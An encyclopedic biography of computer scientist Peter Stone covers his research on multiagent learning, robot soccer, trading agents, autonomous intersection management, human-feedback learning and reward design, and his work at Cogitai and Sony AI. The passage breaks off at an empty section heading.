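# Peter Stone: A Professional Biography, from Robot Soccer at Carnegie Mellon to UT Austin and Sony AI

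## Carnegie Mellon and AT&T Labs: how teams of agents learn

Peter Stone is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning, robotics, and systems in which several programs or robots act at once. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago in 1993, then a master's degree in computer science in 1995 and a PhD in 1998 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Manuela Veloso supervised his doctorate. He worked in the artificial intelligence department of AT&T Labs in New Jersey from 1999 to 2002, then joined the University of Texas at Austin, where he still teaches. According to UT Austin's *Long Bio*, he co-founded the company Cogitai in 2015, served as its president and chief operating officer until 2019, and is now chief scientist of Sony AI, a research arm of the Sony group. In *Peter Stone's Timeline*, Stone dates his start at Sony AI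 to 2019 and his promotion to chief scientist to 2024.

Most of Stone's research concerns agents. An agent is a program or robot that senses, decides and acts in a closed loop. A soccer-playing agent, for example, sees the ball, kicks it, sees where it went, and decides again. A match between two teams of these agents is a multiagent system, in which several agents act at once as teammates, opponents or both. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A programmer could write a simple policy by hand, such as "shoot when close to the goal, otherwise pass." In reinforcement learning, the agent finds its policy by trial and error, learning which actions bring the most reward over time. A formula called the reward function scores what the agent does. The choice of formula matters because a team that earned a point for every completed pass, and nothing for goals,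 might learn to pass endlessly and never shoot.

### Robot soccer as a research problem

The idea of soccer robots came from Alan Mackworth's group, whose Dynamite system had two small robots pushing a ping-pong ball towards opposite goals on a walled field. Stone's doctoral thesis, *Layered Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (1998), explains why larger teams would make a good research problem. Soccer happens in real time, and each agent has both teammates and adversaries. Sensors and motors are noisy, so an agent can't perceive the world or move with complete accuracy. Earlier research had dealt with each of these four difficulties, and sometimes with several together, but not with all of them at once. Chess programs, for example, face an adversary, but they take turns, have perfect information about the board and have no teammates.

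RoboCup, the yearly international robotics competition first held in 1997, grew out of this interest. Hiroaki Kitano and Minoru Asada were among its main promoters. Stone co-wrote two papers that defined its research challenges, one with Kitano, Milind Tambe, Veloso and others on simulated players, and one led by Asada on physical robots. *Layered Learning and Flexible Teamwork in RoboCup Simulation Agents* presents Stone and Veloso's own methods as a direct response to the learning and teamwork challenges set in 1997.

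Stone did most of his thesis experiments in the RoboCup soccer server, a simulator that Itsuki Noda created and Stone helped test. A separate program controls each of a team's eleven players. Each program receives only a partial, noisy view of the field, and sensing and acting run on different clocks, so a player cannot simply wait for a new view before each move. Players can exchange only a few short messages, and some get lost.

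### Layered learning

Stone started from the assumption that no learning method of the time could go straight from a player's raw sensor readings to good team play. His answer was layered learning: learn simple skills first, then use each as a building block for learning the next. Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Layered Learning*, define a layer as a set of five things,

L = (F, O, T, M, h),

where F is the set of input features, O the set of possible outputs, T the training examples, M the learning algorithm, and h the function that the algorithm produces. The layers count as layered learning only if each h directly affects the layer above it. It can supply some of that layer's input features, help to generate its training examples, or remove some of its possible outputs.

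The lowest layer in their soccer team was ball interception. A small neural network with four hidden units learned the angle by which a defender should turn, given the ball's current distance and angle and its distance a quarter of a second earlier. The earlier distance was included because that version of the simulator did not give players the ball's speed. For training, a forward shot repeatedly at a defender who moved at random in front of a goal, and the successful saves became the examples. With 100 examples the defender stopped 63% of shots on target. With about 750 it stopped 91%, and thousands more brought no further gain. A formula worked out by hand did about as well, so the advantage of learning here was that collecting examples took less effort than tuning the behaviour.

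Stone and Veloso next trained agents to evaluate passes. A pass's success depends on where the players stand and how well the receiver and opponents can intercept the ball, so the researchers gave them all the trained interception skill before collecting passing data. A passer then kicked towards teammates scattered at random among opponents. The input was 174 features describing relative positions. Many were probably irrelevant, so the researchers chose a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that can ignore unhelpful inputs. For each possible receiver, the tree gives a number between −1 (certain failure) and 1 (certain success). Passes to a random teammate succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 65% when the passer followed the tree and 79% for passes in the highest band of confidence. These figures include trials in which the tree predicted failure for every teammate and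 the passer had to kick anyway.

The pass most likely to reach a teammate is often not the best one, because a riskier pass forward may lead to a goal. Pass selection, the top layer, therefore had to learn from what happened to the team afterwards, and Stone devised a reinforcement learning method for it called TPOT-RL (team-partitioned, opaque-transition reinforcement learning). "Opaque transition" means that a player who has passed the ball often cannot tell what its teammates and opponents then do. Standard methods such as Q-learning update the value of an action using the situation that follows it, which such a player cannot observe. In TPOT-RL the player instead waits for a longer-term result, such as how the ball next goes out of play, and uses it to update the value of its earlier choice. "Team-partitioned" means that each player learns only for its own position on the field, which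 divides one large problem into smaller ones.

The pass-evaluation tree makes this problem manageable. A player choosing a pass considers its own rough position and one number from the tree for each teammate, instead of the coordinates of every player on the field. The tree also rules out passes it predicts will fail, leaving a choice between shooting and a few plausible passes. Stone and Veloso tested a learning team against one with identical skills that kept passing at random. Over about 160 ten-minute games, the learning team scored far more goals. A team that passes at random is a weak opponent, but Stone also tested the method against opponents that played towards goal. He also applied it to routing packets through a simulated computer network, where a node likewise cannot track a packet after sending it on.

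A single pass can use all three learned skills. Suppose a midfielder has the ball and three teammates within reach. The decision tree gives 0.8 for the left back, 0.7 for a winger and −0.6 for the striker, who has a defender close by. The midfielder rules out the striker because the number is negative, then compares the values it has learned, from its own part of the field, for shooting and for each remaining pass. In earlier games, balls to the winger led to better results than balls to the left back, so it picks the winger even though that pass is slightly less safe. Once the ball is moving, the winger's neural network uses the ball's distance, angle and earlier distance to calculate the turn that should bring the winger to the ball. The tree's estimate of 0.7 was sensible because the tree had learned from players who intercepted in this way.

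### Agreements made before the match

The thesis coordinates players' positions through what Stone calls a locker-room agreement, a set of conventions that every player knows before the game begins. The agreement defines roles, such as defender or winger, each with a home position and a range around it. It also defines formations, such as four defenders, three midfielders and three forwards, and the conditions for switching between them. It includes set plays for situations like corner kicks. Players can swap roles during a match, so a defender who has run far upfield may take over a forward's role while a teammate covers the gap.

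The arrangement suits teams that can communicate freely at some times and hardly at all at others. Before kick-off, communication is safe and unlimited. During play, the players share a single unreliable channel with little capacity, and opponents may interfere with it. If all eleven players already know the same rules, a player can often work out what a teammate will do without a message, and a lost message does less damage. Stone also used parts of this structure on physical robots, which, unlike the simulated players, had a full view of the field from an overhead camera.

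The Carnegie Mellon teams, called CMUnited, were a group effort. In his thesis, Stone credits Sorin Achim with building the robots, Kwun Han and Michael Bowling with much of the robot software, and Patrick Riley with helping to write the 1998 simulation team, all under Veloso's direction. At the first RoboCup in 1997, the small robots won their league and the simulation team reached the semi-finals in a field of 29. In 1998 the small robots won again, and the simulation team came first in a field of 34. The simulation team won again in 1999 in a field of 37.

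It is hard to say how much of this success came from layered learning. Stone and Veloso call the results supporting evidence, not proof, because a competition cannot isolate the effect of one component, and they give a good share of the credit to solid low-level skills and the team structure. The 1997 championship is the weakest evidence for the method, because physical robots won it and the learned layers were built for the simulator. Two rival teams offer a rough comparison. In 1997, one tried to evolve a whole team by genetic programming, in which programs mutate and compete, but ended up writing the basic skills by hand and won two of its four games. In 1998, the other team learned directly from sensor inputs but was eliminated in the first round.

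The main limit of the method is that a person has to choose the layers (here interception, pass evaluation and pass selection), put them in order, and pick a learning algorithm for each. Stone and Veloso acknowledge this, so they call layered learning a paradigm rather than an algorithm. They also suggested using it for language, with layers for word senses, then sentence structure, then meaning. Large language models have since learned to handle all of these from plain text without hand-made layers, which suggests that the need for a person to divide up the task depended partly on the learning methods and computing power of the time.

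### Keepaway at AT&T Labs

At AT&T Labs, Stone began working with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Stone and Sutton observed in *Keepaway Soccer* that a full match was still too hard to learn from start to finish, and that existing successes on parts of the game were difficult to compare because each was built into a different team. They wanted a task small enough to learn as a whole but hard enough to be interesting. Stone, Sutton and Singh introduced one in *Reinforcement Learning for 3 vs. 2 Keepaway*. Three "keepers" try to hold on to the ball inside a square while two "takers" try to win it, and the episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square.

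The fullest account is Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, written after Stone had moved to Texas. Only the keeper with the ball has a decision to learn: hold it, pass to the nearer teammate, or pass to the farther one. Hand-written skills from the CMUnited-99 team carry out the chosen action, and the takers follow a fixed policy. The keeper describes the situation with 13 numbers:

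- the distance of each of the five players from the centre of the square
- its own distance from each teammate and each taker
- for each teammate, the distance to the nearest taker
- for each teammate, the smallest angle between the line of the pass and a taker

The reward for an action is the number of time steps that pass before the next decision. Added up over an episode, these rewards equal the time for which the keepers held the ball, so a keeper that maximises its reward is maximising possession. Each keeper learns separately with a method called Sarsa, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward still to come after taking action a in situation s. After each step it computes the error

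δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. It then shifts the old estimate a little way in the direction of the error. Situations almost never repeat exactly, so the keepers also need to generalise. They do so by tile coding: 32 overlapping sets of intervals cover each of the 13 numbers, and the estimate for an action is the sum of the weights of the 416 intervals that contain the current situation. Similar situations share many intervals, so experience in one carries over to the other.

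*Scaling Reinforcement Learning toward RoboCup Soccer* (Stone and Sutton, 2001) reported the first experiments, in which the players had perfect all-round vision. Keepers who always held the ball kept it for 4.8 seconds on average, those who chose at random for 5.5, and those with a simple hand-written policy for 5.6. Learned policies reached about 15 seconds. The 2005 experiments restored the simulator's noise and narrow field of view. Under those conditions, learned policies kept the ball for between 9.6 and 11.1 seconds after about 25 hours of simulated play, compared with 6.1 seconds for random choice.

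Stone and colleagues also wrote a stronger policy by hand and tuned it by trying about 30 combinations of its two settings. It kept the ball for 9.6 seconds on the 20-metre square, nearly as long as the learned policies. When they changed the size of the square without retuning the policy, the results were mixed.

| Side of square | Hand-written policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 19.8 s | 18.2 s |
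| 25 m | 15.4 s | 14.8 s |
| 20 m | 9.6 s | 10.4 s |
| 15 m | 6.1 s | 7.4 s |
| 10 m | 2.7 s | 3.7 s |

On a large square, keepers do well by following the obvious plan, which is to wait for the takers to come close and then pass to whoever is free. Learning beat careful programming only on a small square, where that intuitive plan fails. The learned keepers did better there by holding the ball longer and often standing together, so that a second player could reach a pass the first one missed.

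In other tests in the same paper, adding two random numbers to the 13 inputs left some runs stuck at a low level of performance. Larger games took longer to learn, roughly 15 hours of simulated play for three against two, 30 for four against three and 70 for five against four. A single learner with two trained teammates improved quickly, but two learners with one trained teammate took about as long as three learners together, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from several players changing their behaviour at once. Keepaway shifted some of the work from programming to learning, but people still chose the skills and the 13 inputs.

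### Bidding agents

Stone's other line of work at AT&T Labs was on agents that trade in markets. In the Trading Agent Competition, which researchers led by Michael Wellman and Peter Wurman first ran in 2000, eight programs act as rival travel agents. Each program has eight clients who want a trip of up to five days, and it buys their flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in 28 simultaneous auctions. A complete trip earns 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day the arrival or departure is off the preferred date, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for entertainment. An incomplete trip earns nothing. The program's score is the total for its clients minus what it spent. Bidding is difficult because the goods depend on each other. For example, a flight home on day four is useless without a room for the night before.

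In *ATTac-2000*, Stone, Littman and colleagues describe the program that won the first competition. At every chance to bid, the program calculated the most profitable set of trips at current prices. It used integer linear programming, an exact method for optimising whole-number choices, and usually finished in less than a second. Flight prices that year had no upward trend, while hotel prices could only rise towards their final level, so the program delayed most purchases and made small bids to keep its options open. Near the end, it bought flights and bid for each hotel room the full amount it would lose without it, often more than $1,000.

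Very high bids for rooms were safe only while few programs made them. The sixteen highest bidders each got a room and all paid the sixteenth-highest bid, so a program could offer $1,000 and pay far less. In the preliminary rounds, the few programs that did this generally beat the rest. Most entrants then copied them, and prices rose sharply in the later games. ATTac-2000 estimated each kind of room's closing price from earlier games and planned around that estimate whenever it was higher than the current price, which steered it away from the most contested nights.

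ATTac-2000 averaged 3,398 points over 13 games in the semi-finals and finals, against 3,283 for the runner-up, RoxyBot. Scores varied by several hundred points from game to game, so that lead could easily have been luck. The controlled trials are better evidence. In them, ATTac-2000 beat variants of itself that bid high without forecasting prices, and it won by thousands of points whenever three or more of those variants took part. Stone and colleagues also pointed out its obvious weakness, that eight copies playing together would all compete for the same rooms and lose heavily.

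For 2001 the organisers made flight prices tend to rise and closed the hotel auctions one at a time in random order, which penalised waiting. The new program, ATTac-2001, had to estimate both the most likely value of each price and how uncertain it was. Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2003) describe the method in *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*. They divided the range of possible price rises at 50 points and used boosting, which combines many simple rules into one accurate predictor, to estimate the chance that a price would rise past each point. Together these chances give a probability distribution. The program then drew possible prices from the distribution, calculated its best result with and without the item, and bid the average difference.

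They illustrate this with a camera and a flash. To the buyer the camera alone is worth $50, the flash alone $10, and the two together $100. The camera will sell for $40, $70 or $95, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. At $40 the buyer takes the camera either way and gains $60 with the flash or $10 without it, so the flash adds $50. At $70 the camera is worth buying only with the flash, which then adds $30. At $95 it is not worth buying at all, and the flash adds its own $10. The right bid for the flash is

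0.25 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = $30,

and the expected price of the flash itself plays no part in it.

ATTac-2001 averaged 3,622 in the 24-game final, just behind livingagents at 3,670. The organisers later found that livingagents had drawn clients who were easier to satisfy, and after they corrected for this, ATTac-2001 led 4,154 to 4,094. UT Austin lists 2001 among Stone's wins, which is true of the corrected scores but not the official ones.

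Of the two leading programs, ATTac-2001 kept revising its bids, while livingagents chose its purchases at the start, bid $1,001 for every room it planned to buy and never changed its plan. In later experiments, Stone and colleagues ran seven copies of an imitation of livingagents against one ATTac-2001. The imitations drove prices so high that their average score was −4,880, while ATTac-2001 averaged 2,431. But a single imitation among seven copies of ATTac-2001 did better than any of them, because the copies kept prices steady.

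In further trials, programs with the boosted price predictor took the top two places after enough retraining, and programs with more accurate forecasts generally scored higher. The ability to sample from the whole distribution of predicted prices had motivated the design, but to the researchers' surprise, planning with the average predicted price worked better. They suspected that the program had too little time to draw enough samples. In 2002 ATTac-2001 led the seeding round but failed to reach the final, probably because of a fault in its newly trained models. It won in 2003 using the models from 2001.

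## The University of Texas at Austin: research, robots and reward design

Stone founded and directs the university's Learning Agents Research Group. He and his students continued to work on robot soccer there, and also studied road traffic and teams whose members have never met. They also examined where the reward in reinforcement learning comes from, a question usually left to the programmer.

### Reserving space at an intersection

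Stone told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) that his doctoral student Kurt Dresner thought of a new use for multiagent systems while waiting at a red light, late for their meeting. If self-driving cars could communicate with a program at the intersection, the program could let them cross from all directions without stopping whole streams of traffic. *Multiagent Traffic Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2004) proposed a first version, and *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) described the full system.

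A car approaching the intersection sends a request to a program called the intersection manager. The request contains the car's arrival time, speed, size, and ability to accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path, recording which tiles the car would cover at each moment. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which also sets how the car may accelerate while crossing. A car without a confirmation must stay out, so it slows down and tries again.

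Suppose a northbound car plans to enter at 12.0 seconds and would cover a tile near the centre from 12.3 to 12.6. The tile is free, so the manager confirms. An eastbound car then asks to enter at 12.1 seconds, which would put it on the same tile from 12.5 to 12.8. The two cars would overlap for a tenth of a second, so the manager rejects the request. The eastbound car slows a little and asks to enter at 12.5. It would reach the tile at about 12.9, after the northbound car has left, so the manager confirms. The eastbound car loses less than half a second, and neither car stops.

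Dresner and Stone measured delay, the extra travel time an intersection causes. In a simulation with three lanes in each direction, the average delay with reservations rose to only 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. They also tried a stop-sign version, in which cars had to halt before reserving. Its average delay was about three seconds above the minimum possible in light traffic, and it grew as traffic increased.

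Their main comparison with traffic lights used a simpler simulator, with one lane each way and no turning or acceleration inside the intersection. In the heaviest traffic, cars arrived faster than lights with periods of 10, 30 or 50 seconds could let them through. Reservations on a grid of four tiles delayed each car by less than a tenth of a second. A finer grid did not always reduce delays. With two lanes each way, a 3 × 3 grid caused longer delays than a 2 × 2 grid, because cars travelling in opposite directions both had to use the middle row.

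Dresner and Stone conclude that reservations can cut delay by a factor of about 100, but all their evidence comes from simulation. They assume that cars follow the protocol, never skid and, in the main experiments, never break down. Under the protocol, a car that receives no confirmation stays out of the intersection, so a lost message can cause a delay but not a crash. Brake failure could cause a crash, which might involve dozens of cars because they pass so close together. In separate trials, an emergency signal from the manager reduced the average number of cars involved to one or two, provided that the manager detected the crash immediately.

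The basic system would leave a human driver stuck at the intersection, so Dresner and Stone also designed a mixed version. It keeps traffic lights for people and lets self-driving cars cross on red if they have a reservation. When half the drivers were human, the humans waited no longer than at ordinary lights. When only 5% were human, a different signal pattern greatly reduced the average delay, but when traffic was sparse the human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights.

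The system serves cars in the order of their requests, regardless of urgency. Vasirani and Ossowski later added auctions that favour drivers who care more about their travel time. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines the questions such a market raises.

### Teammates who have never met

Reservations work because every car follows the same protocol, just as Stone's soccer players relied on rules they had learned before the match. In 2010, Stone and his co-authors described the problem of cooperating with teammates without a plan or protocol agreed in advance, which they called ad hoc teamwork. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the main assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the new agent cannot control its teammates, and the teammates behave cooperatively.

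Early papers assumed that the agent already knew its team and its task, which left only the planning, according to *RecBayes* (2025). In 2017, Samuel Barrett, Stone and colleagues introduced PLASTIC, a method by which an agent can also work out what kind of team it has joined. The agent starts with a library of known teams and a policy suited to each one. As it watches its teammates, it updates the probability of each team by Bayes' rule:

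P(team | action) ∝ P(action | team) × P(team).

Suppose the library contains two soccer teams, and the agent starts by giving each a probability of 50%. In a certain situation, players from team A pass 60% of the time and players from team B pass 20% of the time. After the agent sees one pass in that situation, the probability of team A rises to 75%. After a second, it rises to 90%, and the agent can use the policy that works best with team A. PLASTIC approximates this calculation. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) reports that PLASTIC's developers applied it to simulated soccer, with separate policies for different teams.

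The library is less useful when a new team is unlike anything in it. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) tested a solution in Half Field Offense, a simplified version of simulated RoboCup soccer. The agent reused parameters from policies it had already learned instead of learning to play with the new team from scratch. It adapted quickly and played almost as well as possible from the start.

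PLASTIC also needs a full view of the situation and of its teammates' actions, which a physical robot rarely has. Later methods relax one requirement or the other. Much of the research uses games. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) lists robot soccer, the card game Hanabi and predator-prey, in which several agents try to surround another. Results from these games are weaker evidence about teams in open-ended work, where the possible teammates are harder to list in advance.

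### TAMER: learning from a person's feedback

Many people can recognise good behaviour without being able to program it. W. Bradley Knox, another of Stone's doctoral students, developed a method for them called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. As Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explain, the agent learns a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback on action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

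a* = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a).

After each key press, the program compares the feedback with its prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If the trainer presses no key, the model stays the same, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied.

A TAMER agent only needs to predict the trainer's immediate feedback, whereas the keepaway players add up future rewards. Immediate feedback is enough because a good trainer considers an action's later effects before approving of it. This makes learning much easier but also limits the agent to what the trainer can judge.

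People take time to react, which is a problem in fast tasks. Knox and Stone used one called Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and the agent controlling it chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds. A key press could refer to any of several recent actions, so the program spread the credit over those taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press. Nineteen people trained agents on this task. The four without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better.

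Tetris is slower, and trainers could respond to each move. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had reported an average of more than 50 completed lines by the third game. In the 2009 experiment, nine people trained agents, with two practice runs before the run that counted. Knox and Stone compared the result with published figures for other methods.

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games needed for peak |
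|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods, but three of them eventually played far better. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. The method therefore suits tasks in which practice must be limited and decent performance is enough. Knox and Stone suggested combining it with ordinary reinforcement learning, using human feedback at first and a reward function for later improvement.

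### The crash rates that reward functions accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021), Stone and his colleagues looked for badly designed reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Some of his co-authors worked at the engineering company Bosch.

They developed eight checks. Failing any of these four means that the reward function has a fault:

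- It rewards a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, without safeguards against distorting the goal.
- It ranks two trips differently from how people would.
- It tolerates more risk than people would accept.
- It has a loophole that an agent can learn to exploit.

The other four are warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, a formula tuned by trial and error until the agent behaved well, and an incomplete description of the task.

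In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward depended on how the car drove as well as on the results. One formula, for instance, penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that explained how they had designed their formulas had used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues could calculate how the reward functions in nine papers scored two simple cases, a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays safely parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score.

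The remaining two ranked these cases correctly, but that did not show whether they penalised crashes enough. The researchers therefore calculated the success rate p at which driving scores the same as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 90, and staying parked earns nothing. The equation gives p = 0.9, or nine successes for each crash. If a full trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, driving breaks even at one crash every 9.5 km. At any lower crash rate, the reward function favours driving.

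Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would be rated acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The estimate is rough, but an error in it is unlikely to explain a gap that large. One of the nine papers used a racing video game, so real-world safety standards do not apply to it.

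One possible defence of these formulas is that a heavy crash penalty could teach an inexperienced car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well. Either way, the final reward function would reflect how much risk people accept.

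### What people mean when they prefer one action to another

Researchers can learn a reward function from human preferences instead of writing one themselves. They show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and look for a reward function that explains the answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies also use to train language models. The learned reward function depends on an assumption about how people choose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, again including Stone, argued that the usual assumption is wrong.

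The usual model compares partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within each clip. For clips σ₁ and σ₂, the probability that a person prefers σ₁ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)),

where the logistic function turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Knox and colleagues proposed comparing regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones:

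regret(σ) = Σ[V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)).

Here V*(s) is the total future reward for acting perfectly from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the total for taking action a and then acting perfectly.

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because in the second the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore gives the better clip a 98% chance.

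Preferences based on partial return can also fail to identify the goal. If the reward for every step rose from −1 to +1, two clips of equal length would gain the same amount, so the predicted preference between them would not change. But the agent would now earn the most by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences based on regret would always be enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

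They then tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller gains and losses along the way. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. This means the typical probability given to people's actual choices was about 57% for regret, 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

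Regret had a clearer advantage when the researchers used the preferences to train agents. With small sets of roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-perfect driving more often. With larger sets, both models succeeded, though regret usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had even collected extra data to help the partial-return model. Without that data, it did worse than an agent acting at random.

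The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely in tasks they know little about. The delivery game was designed to make this difficult, but it is still a small grid with known rules. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), considers what happens if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns a function that measures how good each action is compared with the best one, and researchers mistake this for a reward. An agent could use this function by choosing the action with the highest value, much as TAMER does.

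### UT Austin Villa

Stone's robot soccer team, UT Austin Villa, dominated RoboCup's 3D simulation league for years and won the 2012 world championship in the Standard Platform League. All teams in the latter league used the same model of robot, so they competed on software.

In 2024, researchers from UT Austin and the University of Wisconsin–Madison entered the league together as WisTex United. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang et al., 2024) describes their system. They used public software from a German team, B-Human, for vision, walking and other basic skills, and reinforcement learning for decisions during play. The robots learned four behaviours: moving the ball through midfield, fighting for it near an opponent, scoring from close range, and taking up a position while a teammate had the ball. They switched between these behaviours according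 to hand-written rules.

WisTex United won seven of its eight games, outscored its opponents 39 to 7, and won the Challenge Shield, the less competitive of the league's two divisions. To test the design, the researchers gave a robot ten attempts in each configuration to score against a defender and goalkeeper that could not kick. It scored six times with all its behaviours, four times without the close-range behaviour, three times without the ball-fighting one, and never without the midfield one. Ten attempts are too few to be confident about the smaller differences.

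At RoboCup 2026 in Incheon, South Korea, UT Austin Villa finished fourth of 22 teams in the humanoid league (Irving, 2026, *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*). Stone and Joydeep Biswas led a team of three doctoral students and three undergraduates. The robots lost their first match 1–0 but reached the knockout rounds and beat the strong German team HTWK in the quarterfinals. They had trouble finding the ball because the field was larger than their practice field. At indirect free kicks, a robot also kept trying to pass to a teammate when none was on the field. The team thought more testing in simulation would have caught this fault.

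### Choosing what to learn

People chose the four behaviours for WisTex United, just as they had chosen the layers in Stone's thesis and the 13 inputs in keepaway. Stone addressed such choices in an invited talk at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), "From How to Learn to What to Learn in Multiagent Systems and Robotics". According to Sony AI (2026), he said that recent progress had produced powerful new algorithms for how to learn, but argued that it is at least as important for agents in an uncertain world to identify which concepts and smaller problems to learn about. He presented methods for doing this within reinforcement learning.

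### University posts

Stone directed Texas Robotics, the university's robotics programme, for six years. According to *Peter Stone to Lead UT Department of Computer Science as Chair* (Davidson, 2025), it grew from eight to 17 core faculty members in that time, moved into a renovated building and started an undergraduate programme. He gave up the post to succeed Don Fussell in fall 2025 as chair of the computer science department, which had nearly 5,000 students.

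In February 2026, the university system's regents approved a new School of Computing that would combine computer science, information, and statistics and data sciences. The university planned to open the school in fall 2026 and aimed to hire 50 faculty members, according to UT Austin News' *UT Launches New School of Computing*. While Stone was still department chair, the dean of natural sciences, David Vanden Bout, appointed him special adviser for forming the school. Stone was to prepare for the opening with Ken Fleischmann, interim dean of the existing School of Information, and James Scott, chair of statistics and data sciences.

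## Cogitai and Sony AI: continual learning, racing and table tennis

Stone has worked in industry alongside his university work for more than a decade. In September 2015 he founded Cogitai with Mark Ring and Satinder Singh Baveja, a University of Michigan professor who had worked with him on keepaway. Ring was chief executive, Singh Baveja chief scientist and chief technology officer, and Stone president and chief operating officer.

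### Cogitai and continual learning

Cogitai worked on continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning throughout its life and builds new skills on old ones. Ring had written his 1994 doctoral thesis on the subject at UT Austin. According to Sony (2016), he wanted to find a single algorithm that would let an agent keep improving forever with no further help. Supervised learning, by contrast, depends on examples that people have labelled. Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels, but its successes at the time, such as Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, were each limited to one narrow task.

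A continual learner would carry its skills from task to task. A household robot that had learned to open drawers, for example, could use that skill when learning to put away cutlery. This resembles layered learning, except that the agent would have to find the layers itself. In an announcement that Sony (2016) also published, Cogitai predicted that a system able to explore on its own would discover many of the concepts and skills that people have.

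Sony invested in Cogitai in May 2016, and the two companies planned to develop deep reinforcement learning together. Hiroaki Kitano, who had worked with Stone to define RoboCup's research challenges, was then head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and publicly backed the partnership. Peter Wurman, one of the organisers of the first Trading Agent Competition, joined Cogitai by January 2017, according to Sony's *Cogitai Announces Addition of Dr. Peter Wurman, Co-Founder of Kiva Systems* (2017). Wurman had co-founded Kiva, a maker of mobile warehouse robots that Amazon bought in 2012.

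In February 2019 Cogitai released Continua, an online service that customers could license to add reinforcement learning to business processes, software or robots. The company then had about 15 computer scientists with PhDs, according to BigDATAwire's *Putting Continual Learning on AI's Map* (2019). Ring told eWEEK, in *Cogitai Advances AI With 'Self-Learning' Continua Platform*, that most commercial AI found patterns in labelled data but could not make decisions and learn from the results. Continua was meant to do both, a more modest goal than building an agent that discovers human concepts by itself. The descriptions of what Continua could do came from the company.

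Stone's time as president ended in 2019. On 20 November that year, Sony announced Sony AI, a new research organisation with offices in Japan, Europe and the United States, and Stone became head of its American branch. Wurman, who had been Cogitai's vice president of engineering, also moved to Sony AI. Stone said an existing team would become the American branch, concentrate on reinforcement learning and start with games. Sony therefore probably took on much of Cogitai's staff, but it is unclear whether it bought the company.

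### Posts at Sony AI

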